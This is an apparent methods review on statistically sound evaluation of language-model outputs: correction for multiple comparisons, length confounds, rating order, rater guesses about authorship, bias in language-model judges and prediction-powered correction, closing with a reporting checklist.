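Bai and colleagues used a Bonferroni correction for up to 25 comparisons, which lowered their significance threshold to 0.002. They state the threshold and apply it throughout, which few papers do. But the correction raises the cut-off from 1.96 to 3.09 standard errors, so a comparison that would have had 80% power without the correction has only 39%.

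A result that misses such a threshold is weak evidence of no difference. Two language-model judges scored the revised essays, one using the rubric and one without it:

| Judge | Gain with iRULER | Gain with a read-only rubric | Difference | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without rubric | 26.7 | 19.2 | 7.5 | p = 0.0003 |
| With rubric | 30.8 | 23.8 | 7.0 | Not significant |

The two differences are almost the same size, but a reader who looks only at the last column would think the judges disagreed. An exact p-value and an interval in the second row would have prevented this.

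The concept study supports a fairly narrow claim, that raters found the language model's names fitted lists of typical words better than names written by annotators who had seen only those lists. Specialists who had read the underlying texts might have done better. Guo and colleagues limit their own claim well by presenting the system as a possible aid to explanation and saying that the study doesn't show it can make treatment decisions.

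### When longer texts score higher

Even a correctly fitted model estimates only how much higher one system scores, not why. In the Bangla emoji ratings, where the average number of emojis accounted for 78.7% of the variance between systems, Sadab and Sakhawat estimate that each extra emoji was associated with a rating 0.159 points higher. Gemma-3-27B used an average of 4.95 emojis and Grok-4-Fast used 2.58. At that rate, their ratings would differ by 0.38 points, slightly more than the actual difference of 0.34.

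To compare the systems at equal length, Sadab and Sakhawat looked for cases in which two systems had used the same number of emojis for the same sentence. They found 2,599 such pairs, about a third of all possible ones, and recorded how often each system won:

| System | Average emojis | Rank by average rating | Rank at equal length | Win rate at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 4.95 | 1 | 2 | 54% |
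| Mistral-Large | 4.87 | 2 | 5 | 51% |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 4.92 | 3 | 6 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 4.55 | 4 | 7 | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.45 | 5 | 3 | 54% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 2.67 | 6 | 1 | 60% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 3.88 | 7 | 8 | 42% |
| Grok-4-Fast | 2.58 | 8 | 4 | 52% |

A rank correlation of 0.12 means that the two orders are nearly unrelated, though the paper calls this a reversal. The new order isn't trustworthy either, because it comes from the same three raters, one of whom gave 0.33 points more for each extra emoji. Gemini's interval of 54% to 66% implies only about 240 comparisons, although systems averaged 650 each, and its calculation assumes that the comparisons are independent.

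Matching also changes which texts are compared. Gemma almost always used five emojis, so Gemini could be compared with it mainly on the few sentences for which Gemini also used five. Those sentences may be unusual for Gemini, perhaps because they express several emotions. The systems were also paired with different opponents, which makes their win rates hard to compare.

Anyone choosing between systems as they are still needs the unadjusted scores, but a comparison at equal length shows which system uses a fixed amount of space better. Sadab and Sakhawat recommend matching texts by length rather than adjusting scores statistically, and reporting the raw scores as well. Giving both systems the same length limit before they write is better than either method, because nobody has to select unusual texts afterwards.

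Length can also be part of quality. A patient may need the extra explanation in a long answer, but an extra paragraph may defeat the purpose of a summary. GPT-5.1's diabetes answers averaged 211 words, while the clinicians' averaged 73, despite their suggested length of 150 to 250 words. The study may therefore have partly measured how much busy clinicians were willing to write.

Guo and colleagues added word count to their statistical model and found no significant association with overall quality. This doesn't rule out an effect of length, because the human answers were rarely as long as the language model's. One clinician averaged 191 words and the other five averaged about 49, so any comparison at 200 words depends largely on one person's answers. They also found that longer human answers scored lower for empathy, by about 0.24 points per 100 words, but that could be an effect of length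 or of who wrote the long answers.

A second experiment in the advice study shows that edits meant to improve a text can also lengthen it. Kumar and colleagues had a language model edit Reddit comments, with or without guidance from raters' feedback. The originals averaged 113 words, the guided edits 120 and the unguided edits 317. Asked which of four edited replies was most effective overall, raters put the long, unguided edits of Reddit comments first and the short, guided ones last. The long edits may have contained better advice, or raters may have liked their thoroughness. But when asked about long-term benefit, raters put the same long edits third, so they were responding to more than length.

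Systems can also affect variables other than length. Bai and colleagues included the number of revision rounds as a fixed effect, although people who used iRULER needed fewer rounds. Their model therefore compares people who went through the same number of rounds. Estimating the full effect of giving someone the tool would require leaving that variable out.

### Presentation order and guesses about authorship

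Suppose raters give the first text they see an extra 0.2 points. If system A always comes first, it gains 0.2 points however many people take part. Randomizing the order separately for each rater turns this bias into noise, and a fixed effect for position can remove some of the noise. The advice and concept studies randomized the order. Guo and colleagues gave raters anonymized sets of answers but didn't describe the order of the answers in their methods section.

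A text can look better beside weak competitors, even when the texts are shown in random order. Kumar and colleagues point this out about their own results. Raters saw GPT-4o's replies alongside Reddit comments in the first experiment and four improved replies together in the second, so a score of 5.5 in one may not mean the same as 5.5 in the other.

Raters may still recognize the source of a text after the writers' names are removed. In the diabetes study, when raters made a definite guess about whether a person or a language model had written an answer, they were right 87.5% of the time. Only one of the six raters did no better than chance. Several of the paper's coauthors were raters or wrote answers for comparison. Their expectations could have raised or lowered the scores, since some clinicians may be impressed by an AI answer and others suspicious of it.

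Raters in the advice study flagged the language models' replies as AI far more often than the Reddit comments, though they flagged about a fifth of those too. They still preferred the models' replies, so recognizing AI didn't cancel the preference, though it may have strengthened or weakened it.

Adding the guesses to the model as a predictor would not solve this. A thorough answer may lead a rater to guess that a language model wrote it, and adjusting for the guess would then remove part of a real difference. Reporting the gap separately for each rater, including those who couldn't identify the source, is more informative. Researchers could measure the influence of the label itself by showing the same texts marked "human" or "AI" at random.

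### Why agreement does not make a language model a substitute for raters

Bai and colleagues' main outcome has a different problem, because GPT-4.1 both gave the feedback and scored the essays. iRULER users could request edits meant to reach a higher rubric level, and the rubric-based judge then scored the edited essay against the same rubric. Some of the gain could come from essays more closely matching what GPT-4.1 scores highly.

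Bai and colleagues had two writing tutors score 96 of the 192 essays without knowing which feedback each participant had used. The weighted kappa between the tutors' total scores and those of the rubric-based judge was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. However, the results section does not give the tutors' average scores for each kind of feedback, which would have tested the tool directly.

High agreement can't replace that test, because it mostly measures how well the judge's scores separate good texts from bad ones. A comparison of systems depends on whether those scores are biased towards one system. Suppose systems A and B are equally good, human scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the judge's scores match the human scores except that every text by A gets an extra 0.3 points. Agreement is still about 0.98, yet with 200 texts per system, the difference between the systems'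 judge scores would be statistically significant in about 85% of studies.

Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 2 points makes the judge much worse, and its agreement falls to 0.33. The false positive rate also falls, to 27%, because the noise makes the bias harder to detect. An accurate judge can therefore produce more false positives than a poor one with the same bias.

Arawjo found this pattern in simulations. For 1-to-5 scores, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which many researchers would call almost perfect. The risk returned to the intended level only when agreement was above 0.99. For yes-or-no judgements, better agreement reduced the risk, but at a kappa of 0.81, about 37% of studies could still have false positives. Arawjo cites *iRULER* as one of the papers that run tests directly on judges' scores.

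In one example, six language models scored 860 essays by students learning English, on four topics, and Arawjo averaged the six scores for each essay. On 120 randomly chosen essays, the weighted kappa between this average and trained human raters was 0.66, which is conventionally called "substantial" agreement. The language models' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), and three of the six pairs of topics still differed significantly after Holm's correction. The human scores for all 860 essays did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). The models had overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points and underrated those on another by 0.06.

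Bias can also hide a real difference. In Arawjo's simulated example, one version of a writing assistant produced better but shorter texts, and the judge favoured long ones. The judge's scores showed no difference between the versions, although their agreement with human scores was 0.83. After correction, the better version led by 1.43 points on a 25-point scale, close to the true difference of 1.5.

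The correction is called *prediction-powered inference*. People score a random sample of the texts, and the researcher uses the sample to estimate the judge's average error for each system:

corrected mean = judge's mean for all texts + mean of (human score − judge's score) in the sample

If the judge gives A an average of 4.1, and human scores in the sample average 0.3 lower than the judge's, A's corrected mean is 3.8. The evalstats package reduces the weight of the judge's scores if they predict human scores poorly. Its test also accounts for the uncertainty in the estimated error, which simply subtracting 0.3 would leave out. For the student essays, the corrected p-value was 0.31.

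The judge's scores then add less information than their number suggests. If people score *n* of *N* texts, and ρ is the correlation between human and judge scores, the effective number of human scores is:

*n* / [ 1 − ρ² × (1 − *n*/*N*) ]

In the essay example, people scored 30 of about 215 essays per topic and ρ² was 0.42, which is equivalent to having 47 human scores. The judge's scores for the other 185 essays therefore added only as much precision as 17 more human scores would have. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human scores per system and a ρ² of at least 0.4, and advises against using a judge with a ρ² below 0.2. Researchers also have to tune the judge on texts outside the sample, or they will underestimate its errors.

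The method treats the human scores as the standard. If three people supply them, the corrected result reflects those three people's tastes, and how well it applies to other raters remains uncertain, as earlier sections described. Arawjo leaves versions for several disagreeing raters and for linear mixed models to future work.

### What a report must state

- How many people rated the texts, how the researchers recruited them, and how many texts each person rated.
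- How many items, outputs per item and human authors the study included, and where they came from.
- Which raters judged which texts, in what order, and what they knew or guessed about the source.
- The exact question and labels for each criterion.
- The full model formula, including any random effects the researchers dropped and why.
- Each difference in rating points, with its confidence interval, degrees of freedom and exact p-value.
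- Which comparisons the researchers planned, how many they ran, and how they corrected for them.
- The weights behind any average over datasets or criteria.
- The average length of each system's outputs.
- For a language model used as a judge, its version and prompt, how the researchers chose the texts for human scoring, and the corrected result.
- The raters and texts to which the conclusion should apply.
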